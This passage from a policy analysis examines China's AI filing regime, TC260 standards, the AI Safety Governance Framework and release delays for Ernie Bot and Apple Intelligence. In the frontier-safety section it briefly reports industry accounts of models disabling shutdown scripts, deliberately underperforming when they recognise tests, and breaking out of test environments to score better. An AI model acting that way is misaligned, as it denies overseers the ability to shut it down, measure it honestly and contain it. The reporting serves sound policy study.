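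*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that the Chinese word translated as "safety" blurs the line between extreme risks and a much wider range of issues, including control of politically sensitive content. China does require a safety assessment before a chatbot launches, but the assessment includes no tests for bioweapons or runaway models, though readers who follow the Western debate about AI safety will probably expect them.

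TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of its guidance document, uses *anquan* for risks as different as chatbots making things up, models deceiving the people who test them, and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. An official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* could mean any of these. TC260-003 was just as broad. It required companies to assess whether their supply of chips and software was stable, and it also specified how many questions they had to write about subversion.

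The ambiguity also helps people in China who worry about frontier risks. They can raise the subject within an existing programme that has a budget and a regulator, instead of arguing for a new one.

### Where the severe risks appear

TC260-003 addresses frontier safety in one sentence, in Chapter 4. Providers must pay close attention to long-term risks, exercise caution toward AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and focus on the danger that generative AI could write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The assessment a company submits with its filing covers Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could score "conforms" on every item without having done anything about these risks. The 2025 standard includes no equivalent sentence in its requirements or risk list.

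The drafters knew about these dangers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, is listed as a drafter of TC260-003. Sheehan and Singer quote a later explanation of the framework's second version, in which Hong calls the discussion of existential risks one of the most important updates.

TC260 has published three versions of the framework, each during the CAC's annual cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the framework a governance "toolbox" rather than a new law. The first version, published on 9 September 2024, already mentioned the danger that AI could help malicious people learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons, and the more remote possibility of AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control.

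The more detailed version of 15 September 2025 proposed keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training sets, and installing circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warned that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. The framework introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on a system's purpose, its level of intelligence and how widely it is used, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, writing on the CAC's website, called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap".

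TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), from the website of the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that the CAC guided the work and that the CAC's data and technology centre helped to write it. The third version is much more concrete about dangerous behaviour. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It warns that AI agents could launch cyberattacks on their own while pursuing a legitimate task, and that AI may be starting to improve itself faster than people can foresee or control.

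The framework does not create a filing test. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it is not mandatory, but adds that regulators may use it as a benchmark. The framework's third version also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority".

The framework still has some influence on binding rules. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first version, and the standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within the following year. Ten days after the second version came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into standards and regulatory tools faster than the United States would. They also write that controlling politically sensitive content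 has been the "core driver" of China's binding AI rules so far, and that this is unlikely to change.

TC260 issued separate guidelines on emergency response in September 2025, after a draft in December 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (James Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the guidelines' ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The incidents include AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models, and backdoors (hidden weaknesses that an attacker can trigger later). Under the guidelines, companies should prepare in advance, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, respond quickly and review incidents afterwards. The guidelines are advice on running a service, and they set no threshold that a model must meet before launch.

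The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law is binding, but it calls for risk monitoring and assessment without specifying which capabilities to assess, who should assess them or what result should stop a release.

| Document | Severe risks covered | Legal force | Effect on a filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260-003 (February 2024) | One sentence, with no test | Technical document | Yardstick for assessments before the national standard |
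| GB/T 45654-2025 (in force November 2025) | None in its requirements or risk list | Recommended standard | De facto benchmark |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, 2025, 2026) | Weapons, loss of control and, in most detail in 2026, cyberattacks | Not binding | No test; regulators may consult it |
| Emergency response guidelines (September 2025) | AI-generated cyberattacks, among other incidents | Guidance | No launch threshold |
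| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | AI risks in general | Binding | No test of its own |

The more a document has to do with frontier risks, the less it affects whether a chatbot can launch.

### Protecting the user

China's rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, address harm to the people using the product, so they do not fit neatly under either content control or frontier safety. The framework's second version included a warning about people becoming emotionally dependent on systems that behave like humans. The third version adds mistaken identity, manipulation and psychological harm in its discussion of robots and other AI with a physical body.

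The national standard already included some limited protections for users. If a chatbot is suitable for minors, guardians must be able to limit the time a child spends on it. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and the setting should be no more than four clicks from the main screen. The standard also lists harm to someone's physical or mental health as one of its 31 risks.

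A question bank is a poor way to test for emotional dependence, though. Each answer from an AI companion may be harmless, but hundreds of them over several months can keep a lonely teenager from seeing friends. This kind of harm grows with the number of users, and no one can observe much of it before launch. The companion rules partly address this by requiring a new assessment once a service has grown large.

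Unlike the framework, the companion rules are binding, and they took effect less than a year after the subject came up in the framework's second version. So Chinese officials can regulate non-political AI risks quite quickly when they want to. TC260's documents have included severe risks from capable models since early 2024, but there is still no binding test for them.

### Is content control a form of safety?

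In one sense, the content tests are clearly about safety. The Party regards unrest as a danger to the country, and the rules that led to the filing system were about crowds forming online. A chatbot that repeats a false rumour during a flood could get people killed. Several of the 31 risks, such as ethnic hatred and the promotion of terrorism, are harms that most governments would recognise.

The claim is harder to defend if it means that a model that passes the tests is also unlikely to cause severe harm, as two hypothetical models illustrate.

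Lotus gives officially acceptable answers about Taiwan, the Party and Chinese history. It declines crude requests for malware, but if someone gives it the code of a hospital's computer system and asks for a security audit, it lists the weaknesses and writes a working program that exploits them. Thistle's developer kept material on cyberattacks out of the training data and found in testing that the finished model could not carry one out. But Thistle talks frankly about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 and will discuss whether Taiwan should be independent.

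The system would keep the safer model, Thistle, from the Chinese public and let the more dangerous one, Lotus, through. Lotus passes because the required questions do not test its dangerous skill, and an accurate description of a software flaw contains no subversion, discrimination or defamation. Even if testers classified the program as illegal content, Lotus could give a few such answers and still score above 90 per cent. Thistle fails because, if it answers every question on the three plainly political risks, it refuses only about 88 per cent of the questions it should refuse.

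Training a model to refuse extremist questions may also make it more careful with questions about weapons, and a company with a competent team for the first task can use the same people for the second. A filing number might therefore be weak evidence that a company is careful about safety in general, but it is not evidence about a model's capabilities, because the standard does not require anyone to measure them.

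The pass marks are also too low for severe risks. If a model refuses 95 per cent of political questions, one in twenty gets an answer that the Party dislikes, and the damage is limited. But a single answer with instructions for a biological weapon may be enough to cause severe harm. If each attempt to get those instructions had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting them. Attempts are not independent, since some wordings work far better than others, but that also helps a determined attacker.

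### What content testing could contribute

Content testing has still given China powers and skills that a frontier safety regulator would want. Officials can already try a model before its launch and make the company explain its data and algorithms. Companies have learned to write test questions, judge answers, retrain a model and assess it again after a major update. A government that began with frontier safety would have to build all this from nothing.

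Zhang and colleagues accept that the current rules are aimed mainly at content and security problems, not at preventing catastrophes. But they think China could build on its assessment before release, continuous monitoring and rapid response to address more severe threats, and they recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk. In their view, the numerical thresholds in the national standard show that China is willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards".

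That last step goes too far, because the thresholds measure how often a model produces forbidden content and how often it refuses to answer, not what it is capable of. They are still useful evidence that regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds and make companies meet them.

The rest of the argument holds only if the skills used to test political content carry over to testing dangerous capabilities. Judging a paragraph about separatism takes a trained reader with a rule book. Finding out whether a model can break into a network takes specialists, isolated computers with realistic targets, and many attempts in which the model uses tools over dozens of steps. Testers also need to be able to tell when a model is hiding what it can do. The framework's third version describes models that do this, and such models can easily tell they are being tested when the questions come from a standard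 bank.

Switching off moderation on a test account removes the filters around a model, but the model will still refuse what it was trained to refuse. To find the worst it can do, a tester would need a version without that training, or the right to retrain it. Testing at the time of filing may also come too late, because a company may have been using the model internally for months by then.

Some of these skills appear to exist outside the filing system. Zhang and colleagues note that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported in November 2025 on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. The institute rated two high-risk, and one of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. This is much closer to a frontier safety test than anything in the national standard. The newsletter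 AI Safety in China also reports that an evaluation by a major state-affiliated think tank found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that regular professional testing was urgently needed to check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the state radio's website. Under the national standard, companies are already supposed to inspect their models for backdoors, and assessors check this by reading the companies' technical plans and inspection records.

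## Which releases did the rules delay?

The CAC does not publish pending applications, so outsiders cannot list every product it has delayed. There is enough public information to trace two cases. Chinese companies unveiled their first chatbots in the spring of 2023 and opened them to the public at the end of that summer. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's devices, reached American users in October 2024, and Apple plans to bring it to China in December 2026.

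Both products existed long before the Chinese public could use them. It is hard to say how much of the wait the filing caused, because the companies had other problems to solve at the same time.

### The chatbots of 2023

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. People could use it only by invitation until 31 August, when it opened to everyone. Hogue-Spears, in *China's “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, notes that this was only 16 days after the Interim Measures took effect, and argues that published requirements let well-prepared companies deploy faster.

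Baidu waited longer than sixteen days, which would have been quick for any regulator. Its product had been in restricted use since March, and the rules changed while it waited. The final text came out on 13 July, according to *China's New AI Regulations*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Part of Ernie Bot's wait | Days | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 16 March to 11 April | 26 | Synthetic-media rules in force; no draft on generative AI |
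| 11 April to 13 July | 93 | Draft published; final text unknown |
| 13 July to 15 August | 33 | Final text published but not yet in force |
| 15 to 31 August | 16 | Interim Measures in force |

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August and covered only the last 16 of the 168 days. By Zhang's account, the CAC let 11 companies launch on 31 August. It could hardly have examined all their models in 16 days, so officials had probably started earlier in the summer. The companies had no published pass marks to prepare for, because the first draft of the test criteria only appeared in October. Hogue-Spears's argument about published requirements therefore fits later applicants better than it fits Baidu.

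The other companies in the group had waited for very different lengths of time. Zhipu, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, had been running an invitation-only test since March, and SenseTime had shown its chatbot in April. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, began testing its Doubao chatbot in August, so it waited only a couple of weeks. Alibaba had presented its Tongyi Qianwen model (Qwen in English) in April, but it was not ready to open with the others and opened the model to the public in mid-September. The list grew slowly at first, reaching 64 registered services by December 2023, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025).

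### What else could explain the five months?

Baidu may have limited access to Ernie Bot in the spring because the chatbot was still unreliable. At the launch, chief executive Robin Li showed recorded demonstrations instead of using it live, and the company's shares fell that day. Product quality is a less convincing explanation for the delay in the summer. In late June Baidu announced a new version of the underlying model and said it beat ChatGPT on several tests, but the public still had to wait two more months.

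A shortage of chips could also explain the wait. American export controls had cut Chinese companies off from Nvidia's best processors in October 2022, and a free chatbot with millions of users needs a great deal of computing power. Baidu could meet the demand once Ernie Bot was released, and reported that it answered more than 33 million questions in its first 24 hours. But Baidu may not have had that capacity in April, and may have spent part of the wait building it.

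Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu and ByteDance opened their models to the public on the same day because the CAC let them, so at least the last stretch of their wait was regulatory. The companies had different models, chip supplies and budgets. If quality or computing power had held them back, they would probably have opened on different days.

Delays caused by caution before the rules were settled are harder to classify. The April draft would have required a security assessment before any public launch, and a company that opened in May risked having to close again in August, so Baidu had good reason to wait. Regulation causes this kind of delay, but through uncertainty about the rules rather than a test that found a problem with a model. A clear rule in force from the start would have prevented it.

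Google provides a rough comparison. It opened its Bard chatbot to a waiting list on 21 March 2023, five days after Baidu's event, and dropped the list on 10 May. Google needed no American regulator's permission, so its seven weeks of restricted access suggest how long a cautious company might hold back by choice. If Baidu would have held back equally long without the rules, regulation accounts for the remaining 118 days of its delay. A stricter count, starting on 13 July when the final text set out what companies had to do, gives seven weeks.

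The delay was probably closer to four months than seven weeks, given that Baidu had an improved model in June and the draft rules already pointed towards an assessment before launch. This is still an estimate from one comparison, and Google may have been unusually slow because it had a reputation for accuracy to protect.

Baidu kept developing its model during the wait, and it trained and released a new version while the chatbot was still open only to invited users. The wait delayed public access by about three months but seems to have had little effect on the engineers' work.

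### How Apple Intelligence reached the Chinese iPhone

Apple Intelligence rewrites and summarises text, translates conversations and removes unwanted objects from photos. Some of these features run on the phone. In the United States, Apple pairs its own technology with outside models such as ChatGPT.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple announces Apple Intelligence |
| October 2024 | First features launch in the United States |
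| February 2025 | Alibaba's chairman confirms a partnership for China |
| 31 March 2026 | The features appear on some mainland iPhones by mistake |
| 8 July 2026 | The iPhone service passes the filing |
| 29 September 2026 | Apple's folding phone gets a renewed network licence |
| 15 October 2026 | Tim Cook says that China has approved the service |
| 4 November 2026 | Developers in China get a test version |
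| 9 November 2026 | Shanghai's regulator announces a filing for tablets and laptops |
| December 2026 | Planned launch for consumers with iOS 27.3 |

The CAC published the July filing a week after it was completed. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the list contained seven services and that the regulator had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones. Samsung, Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Nubia were also on the list.

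Another permit followed the filing. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) describes records from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which licenses phones to connect to the network. The ministry renewed the licence for the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone, on 29 September, and the new records list filing numbers for Apple Intelligence and two Alibaba models. Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, announced the approval the day after the records became public. He promised a test version that month, and it arrived a few days late.

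In November the Shanghai branch of the CAC added tablets and laptops to the filing, which is held by an Apple subsidiary in the city, according to 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026). Apple has not said when Apple Intelligence will launch on those devices in China, according to EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026). It had not launched on iPhones there by the start of December either. Apple sent developers a third test version of iOS 27.3 on 1 December, and 快科技 expected the finished update later that month in *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

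### Where the 26 months went

The CAC is responsible for only part of the 26 months between Apple Intelligence's American launch and its planned Chinese one. News reports commonly describe the delay as two years of regulatory trouble. ChinaTechNews's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), a repost of a MacRumors story, attributes that description to Bloomberg.

For roughly the first four months, Apple had no confirmed Chinese partner. Apple Intelligence also did not support Chinese anywhere until iOS 18.4, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. That update came out at the end of March 2025, and a Chinese launch before then would have made little sense even without a regulator.

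In February 2025, Apple World Today reported that Apple and Alibaba had submitted their jointly developed features for approval. The filing went through in July 2026, almost 17 months later. The average in Beijing is two months, although Apple applied in Shanghai.

Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, which look like a date, 16 June 2025. If Shanghai logged the formal application that day, the review took 387 days. This is a guess, because China Daily prints the number without explaining it, and the digits may mark different stages in different years. Alibaba's number for Qwen contains 20230901, a date less than two weeks before that model opened to the public.

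Apple was also still working on the product. On 31 March 2026 some mainland users found the features switched on, and Apple withdrew them the same day and blamed a software fault, according to City News Service's *Apple Says Chinese Mainland iPhone AI Rollout Not Official* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *After a Two-Year Wait, Apple AI for China Finally Receives Its "Pass"!* (2026), which wrongly dates the episode to July, reports that these users' phones downloaded about 9.5 gigabytes of models and that translation, writing tools and photo editing all worked. But part of the image recognition depended on Google's image search, which does not work normally in mainland China.

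That version was usable more than three months before the filing went through, which is good evidence that the paperwork lagged behind the software. The dependence on Google is evidence that the software wasn't quite finished, but Apple could presumably have switched off one feature if that had been the only obstacle.

After the filing, the ministry took another 83 days to renew the folding phone's licence. The remaining two months or more were mostly taken up by Apple's own testing and software update schedule. The filing can therefore account for at most about 17 months of the delay, and its own share is smaller because Apple was also adapting the product during that time.

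The December launch will also leave some features out. The new AI version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is missing from the test version described in 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). The filing doesn't fully explain its absence. 9to5Mac reported that in July the new Siri worked only in English and in a few countries, so most of the world was waiting for it too.

### Must a foreign company use a Chinese model?

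The Interim Measures require foreign investors in generative AI to follow the laws on foreign investment, but they contain no rule on whose model a product must use. Many reports nonetheless treat the use of a Chinese model as a legal requirement. 9to5Mac writes that Chinese law only permits a partnership with a Chinese AI company, and BGR refers to a government requirement to use local models, which it says applies only to devices bought in China.

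The CAC seems to enforce the requirement through the filing, since it can block American models by withholding acceptance and does not need a written ban. A company in Apple's position will therefore look for a partner that the CAC already knows. Apple talked to several Chinese companies before it chose Alibaba, and a source told Reuters in July 2026 that Baidu's models would also be part of the service.

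Samsung began selling its Galaxy S24 phones in China in January 2024 with AI features that used Baidu's Ernie model. A foreign phone maker could offer generative AI to the Chinese public less than six months after the first chatbots opened if a Chinese partner supplied the model.

*Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba's support*, an August 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, cites unnamed sources as saying that Apple trained its own model for China. Apple went through the full filing, like Kapok, rather than the simpler registration that was enough for Ferry. If Reuters is right, Apple's long wait was partly due to wanting more control over the product than Samsung had asked for.

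The same report suggests that China does not exclude foreign models altogether. Apple's Shanghai subsidiary now holds a filing for a service that apparently runs on a model Apple trained. Apple needed Alibaba's support to obtain the filing, and nothing suggests that the CAC would accept the model Apple uses in the United States.

ChatGPT and Claude are not available in mainland China, but their owners don't want to enter that market, so the two products are poor examples of releases that the filing delayed. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there when the CAC wrote the Interim Measures, and in July 2024 it cut off Chinese developers who were using its models through its API.

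### Washington and the trade war

In 2025, White House officials and members of Congress also questioned Apple about the Alibaba deal. They worried that it would help a Chinese company improve its models and spread chatbots that follow Chinese censorship rules. The objections could have made Apple slower or more careful, and they are one reason a company might prefer its own model. But the US government did not block the partnership, and Apple announced it on 31 October 2026, according to 金融界's *苹果国行Apple智能开放测试，计划12月随iOS 27.3正式版推出* (2026).

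Trade tension could have led Chinese officials to delay approving Apple Intelligence. iDrop News' *Apple to Launch Apple Intelligence in China amid US Concerns* reports fears that the tariff war between China and the United States would delay the launch. Apple is among the most valuable American companies with a large business in China, so its application would be an obvious one to hold during a negotiation. The filing process has no deadline, which would make holding it easy. This makes the suspicion worth taking seriously, but it doesn't prove that anyone in Beijing ordered a delay.

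### Does the government approve each update?

ChinaTechNews writes that Apple has to accept some form of Chinese government approval as part of the arrangement, but the claim is second-hand and neither party has confirmed it. If officials had to clear every new version of a model, each update would be delayed, and Chinese iPhones would always be behind. The CAC's July notice, reproduced in IT之家's *苹果 Apple 智能在列，网信部门发布 7 款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), only announces seven new filings under the Interim Measures and sets no condition on updates.

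On paper, the 2022 algorithm rules only require a company to report changes, not to ask permission for them. But some changes do go back to the regulator. The July filing covered only phones, and Apple needed an addition to it before it could offer the service on tablets and laptops. Apple has also said that it will support other platforms once it has the necessary approvals, according to 凤凰网. It is still unclear whether a better model on the same phone would also need approval.

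### Restraint or protection?

Baidu's delay was a few months at most, and Apple's was about a year and a half. The two periods are not directly comparable. In 2023 the CAC was still building its system and wanted to get a first group of companies through it. By 2025 the system was running, and Apple submitted an unfamiliar product that stored its models on the phone. Even so, the difference is far too large for paperwork to explain.

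A state shows restraint when it gives up something it wants in order to reduce a risk. In 2023, China's leaders wanted an answer to ChatGPT, yet they delayed the companies most likely to provide it. Protection of domestic industry can't explain why officials held back domestic companies, though it might explain why they felt able to take their time, since ChatGPT was not competing for the same users. Evidence about the risk is missing. For the delay to count as restraint in the full sense, officials would have to have found faults in models that were ready to launch, and the companies would have to have fixed those faults before launching. The CAC has published no evidence of this for the first group. From what is known of later tests, any faults would mostly have concerned forbidden content.

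Apple's delay needs stronger evidence to count as restraint, because it hurt China less. While Apple Intelligence was unavailable, Huawei and Xiaomi could advertise something the iPhone lacked. The July list shows Apple and its Chinese rivals cleared on the same day, but those rivals had by then been selling phones with generative assistants for a couple of years, so the shared date is not evidence of equal treatment. The delay would count as restraint only if a Chinese company with a similar service on the phone had waited about as long, and for the same reasons.

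There is also some evidence against the protection theory. 金融界 reports that Apple's sales in Greater China grew 21 per cent in the quarter from July to September 2026, when its phones there still had no Apple Intelligence. If the delay was meant to help Chinese phone makers, it was not working very well by the end. However, the requirement for a local partner did help Chinese model makers. Alibaba's models will now be on every recent iPhone sold in mainland China whose owner turns them on, and TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen to be integrated into Apple Intelligence* (2026) describes plans to put them on Apple's tablets, computers and headset as well.

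The partner requirement also helps with content control. Alibaba has its own filings to protect and answers to the CAC every day, so officials can reach it more easily than a company in California. Because the requirement serves both content control and protection, the length of Apple's wait does not indicate which mattered more. A better test would be a foreign model that had no Chinese partner but met every pass mark in the national standard. If the CAC accepted it at about the usual speed, content control would be enough to explain Apple's wait, whereas another 17-month delay in Shanghai would make protection the likelier reason.

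## Has the filing system slowed Chinese releases overall?

The filing system has probably not slowed releases much for the leading companies. A company that opens its own chatbot to the mainland public for the first time seems to wait two to five months for a filing number. It can then apparently release new versions of the model without waiting again. These conclusions are uncertain because the CAC does not publish waiting times. The evidence consists of its lists of successful applicants, a few remarks by officials and lawyers, and datasets that researchers have built from the lists.

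### How fast the list has grown

The CAC published totals irregularly at first and now does so every two months. Cui reports the figures for December 2023 and August 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) gives those for the end of 2024, and Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) gives those for March 2025. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2025) give the August 2025 totals in *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）*, GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) gives those for 1 November, and MLex gives those for the end of 2025.

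The 2026 totals for February and the additions for March and April come from the Digital Policy Alert tracker. The June figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), the August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the October figures from the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice.

| Date | Total filings | New filings per month since the previous row | Total registrations |
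|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | | |
| August 2024 | 188 | about 16 | |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | about 24 | 105 |
| 31 March 2025 | 346 | 15 | |
| 31 August 2025 | 538 | 38 | 263 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 37 | 306 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 69 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 24 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 36 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 60 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 62 | 731 |
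| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 67 | 955 |

The trend is clearer over longer periods. The CAC accepted about 20 filings a month between August 2024 and March 2025, about 43 a month from then until June 2026, and about 64 a month over the next four months. The jump at the end of 2025 and the slump that followed look like a rush to clear applications before the new year, followed by the Spring Festival holiday. The four months covering the jump and slump average 46 filings a month.

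Registrations have grown faster still. They made up 31 per cent of products cleared in 2024, 43 per cent in 2025 and 51 per cent in the first ten months of 2026. In September and October 2026, the authorities cleared 357 products by either route, more than the 343 they cleared in all of 2024.

### Why more approvals need not mean shorter waits

A threefold rise in the number of services the CAC clears doesn't necessarily mean that companies wait less. When the length of a queue is stable, the average wait in months equals the number of applicants waiting divided by the number cleared each month (Little's law). The CAC publishes the number cleared, but not the number waiting.

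The published lists don't show how long services wait to be cleared. If the CAC cleared 65 services a month, the average wait would be two months with a backlog of 130 services and ten months with a backlog of 650, but the lists would be identical.

Waiting times can grow even when the CAC approves more services each month, if the backlog grows faster than approvals. For example, if 40 services were waiting in 2024 and the CAC cleared 20 a month, a new applicant could expect to wait two months. If 325 are waiting now and the CAC clears 65 a month, a new applicant can expect to wait five months.

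The lists also leave out companies that have not yet passed. Suppose 100 companies apply in January, 60 pass after two months, and the other 40 are still retuning their models a year after applying. The average for completed filings would be two months, but the average wait so far for all 100 companies would be six months and still rising. Repeated retuning makes such long waits plausible, but no source shows how many companies face them.

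### What the count is a count of

The totals are also a poor measure of how many models China has produced. Sabio explains in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that a company needs the full filing if it runs an open model on its own servers, even if it hasn't changed the model. A hundred companies that each install the same DeepSeek model could therefore add a hundred filings.

Local subsidies also push up the number of filings. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry entries up to November 2025, found dozens of cities offering one-time rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000) per filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its maximum from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. For a small company, the reward can be worth more than the product. These subsidies bring in more applicants, which lengthens the wait for everyone else unless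 the CAC hires more testers.

*Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an earlier dataset from the Chinese policy consultancy Trivium China, counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025. Of these, 3,234 were on the older algorithm list, where the check is mostly a formality. Trivium estimated that the CAC was approving 250 to 300 more tools each month, but in the first quarter of 2025 the CAC accepted only about 15 filings a month under the heavier generative AI procedure. Using Trivium's monthly figure as the speed of that procedure would overstate it by a factor of more than 15.

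Trivium's other 505 entries came from the generative AI lists, although the CAC had announced only 346 filings by the end of March. The most likely explanation is that Trivium added filings and registrations together. Trivium warns of duplicates and small errors in the data. It also found 971 self-described "large models" and guessed that most were lightly retrained copies of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

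Neither dataset is much use for ranking companies. In Trivium's count, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries and DeepSeek had three.

### How long companies actually wait

Qian estimates that the official review takes two to five months for companies that trained or fine-tuned a model, and two to three months for those that deployed an existing one. This is the most useful estimate available, but Qian says the time varies a lot from case to case, and gives no breakdown by year or province.

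The listings that followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 give some support to these figures. Qian found that newly listed deployments surged about three months after the release, and newly listed models about six months after. The CAC's own totals roughly fit this, since filings rose from 15 a month in the first quarter to 38 a month between April and August.

If a review takes two to three months and the deployments surged three months after R1's release, companies must have submitted them within weeks of the release. For those companies, the review took up most of the time between R1's release and deployment. A ten-week review takes more than three times as long as building a product in three weeks, but only about a fifth as long as training a model for a year. So the procedure probably slows quick, simple products more than it slows the most advanced models.

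Officials in Beijing say the city's average time has fallen from four months to two, according to the February 2026 report by GMT8 Press. GMT8 Press credits individual guidance with helping 54 models complete filing and 43 products complete registration. Both averages are within Qian's range.

Beijing may not be typical, though. The city had more than 200 filed models in January 2026, or 30 per cent of the national total, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Its share of new filings has been lower since then. Beijing added 43 models between late February and 23 July, rising from 216 to 259, while the whole country, Beijing included, had already added 192 by the end of June.

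The measured filing time also depends on when counting starts. Qianlong's *备案259款、日均调用量超14亿次！北京亮出"AI家底* (2026) describes four "service stations" in Beijing that explain the rules, guide companies through the steps and check their papers before submission. Li Degang, deputy director of Beijing's internet office, said this help had greatly shortened the filing process. It may well have, because a complete application needs fewer rounds of comments. But if a company spends six weeks at a service station and then two months in the formal procedure, an average that counts only the formal procedure will understate its wait.

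Consultants who sell help with filings describe a longer process than Beijing's officials do. Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that consultation before the formal submission adds one to three months, and Sabio writes that a full filing can take several months. The consultants' estimates are probably too long, because these firms earn more when companies think the procedure is difficult, and the officials' are probably too short, because they want their city to look efficient.

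Applicants are responsible for some of the wait, because each round of corrections depends on how quickly their own engineers work. According to Sabio, a common cause of delay is that the safety assessment describes a control that doesn't work or is missing from the product the testers receive.

The promises to simplify have had their clearest effect on registration. The national filing procedure for a company's own model still has the same two levels of review as when CAC head Zhuang Rongwen promised to improve the process in August 2024. For registration, Beijing now plans a trial in which its service stations handle applications and the city's internet office checks a sample. Qianlong reports that the stations' annual assessment will consider both the number of registrations and the quality of the products. A station assessed partly on the number of registrations has a good reason to process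 applications quickly.

If Qian's range holds nationally, multiplying monthly filings by the wait in months gives a rough size for the hidden queue (Little's law). At 65 filings a month, about 130 services would be waiting at any time if the wait is two months, and about 325 if it is five. The CAC could check this estimate quickly.

### The models that are not on the list

In May 2024 the Chinese technology news site 36Kr estimated that China had 305 large models and about 45 per cent had completed the filing process. That is about 137 models, which fits the CAC's lists. The first consolidated list, in April 2024, had 117 services, according to Sabio, and the total reached 188 in August.

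Not all of the other 168 were refused. Bit Wise, who reports the estimate, notes that academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to open them to the public. If none of those 60 had been filed, 137 of the remaining 245 (56 per cent) had.

That leaves 108 models, many of which could have been waiting. The CAC was accepting about 16 filings a month in that period. If the average wait everywhere was four months, as it used to be in Beijing, about 64 models would have been in the queue. The other 44 could easily be models sold only to businesses for internal use, models whose developers had given up on them, and models that officials kept sending back. 36Kr's figure is therefore what one would expect even if the CAC turned nobody away, though this arithmetic doesn't prove that it turned hardly anyone away.

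A later comparison looks worse for applicants but is even less informative. China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025) takes its total from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai. By then the CAC had accepted just over 490 filings, about a third of that total. The drop from 45 per cent could mean that the queue had grown. It could also mean that the conference counted several versions of the same model, which the CAC lists only once, or included models that companies had only published for download.

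Some services avoid the wait by launching without a filing. Beijing's internet office removed 57 apps in the first phase of the 2026 campaign against unlawful AI applications, according to Qianlong. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it may include few unfiled services.

### Does each new version need a new filing?

For the leading companies, whether every new version has to wait for approval matters more than how long approval takes. A single three-month wait would only delay a company's entry into the market, but a wait of that length for every version would keep Chinese users permanently behind the latest releases.

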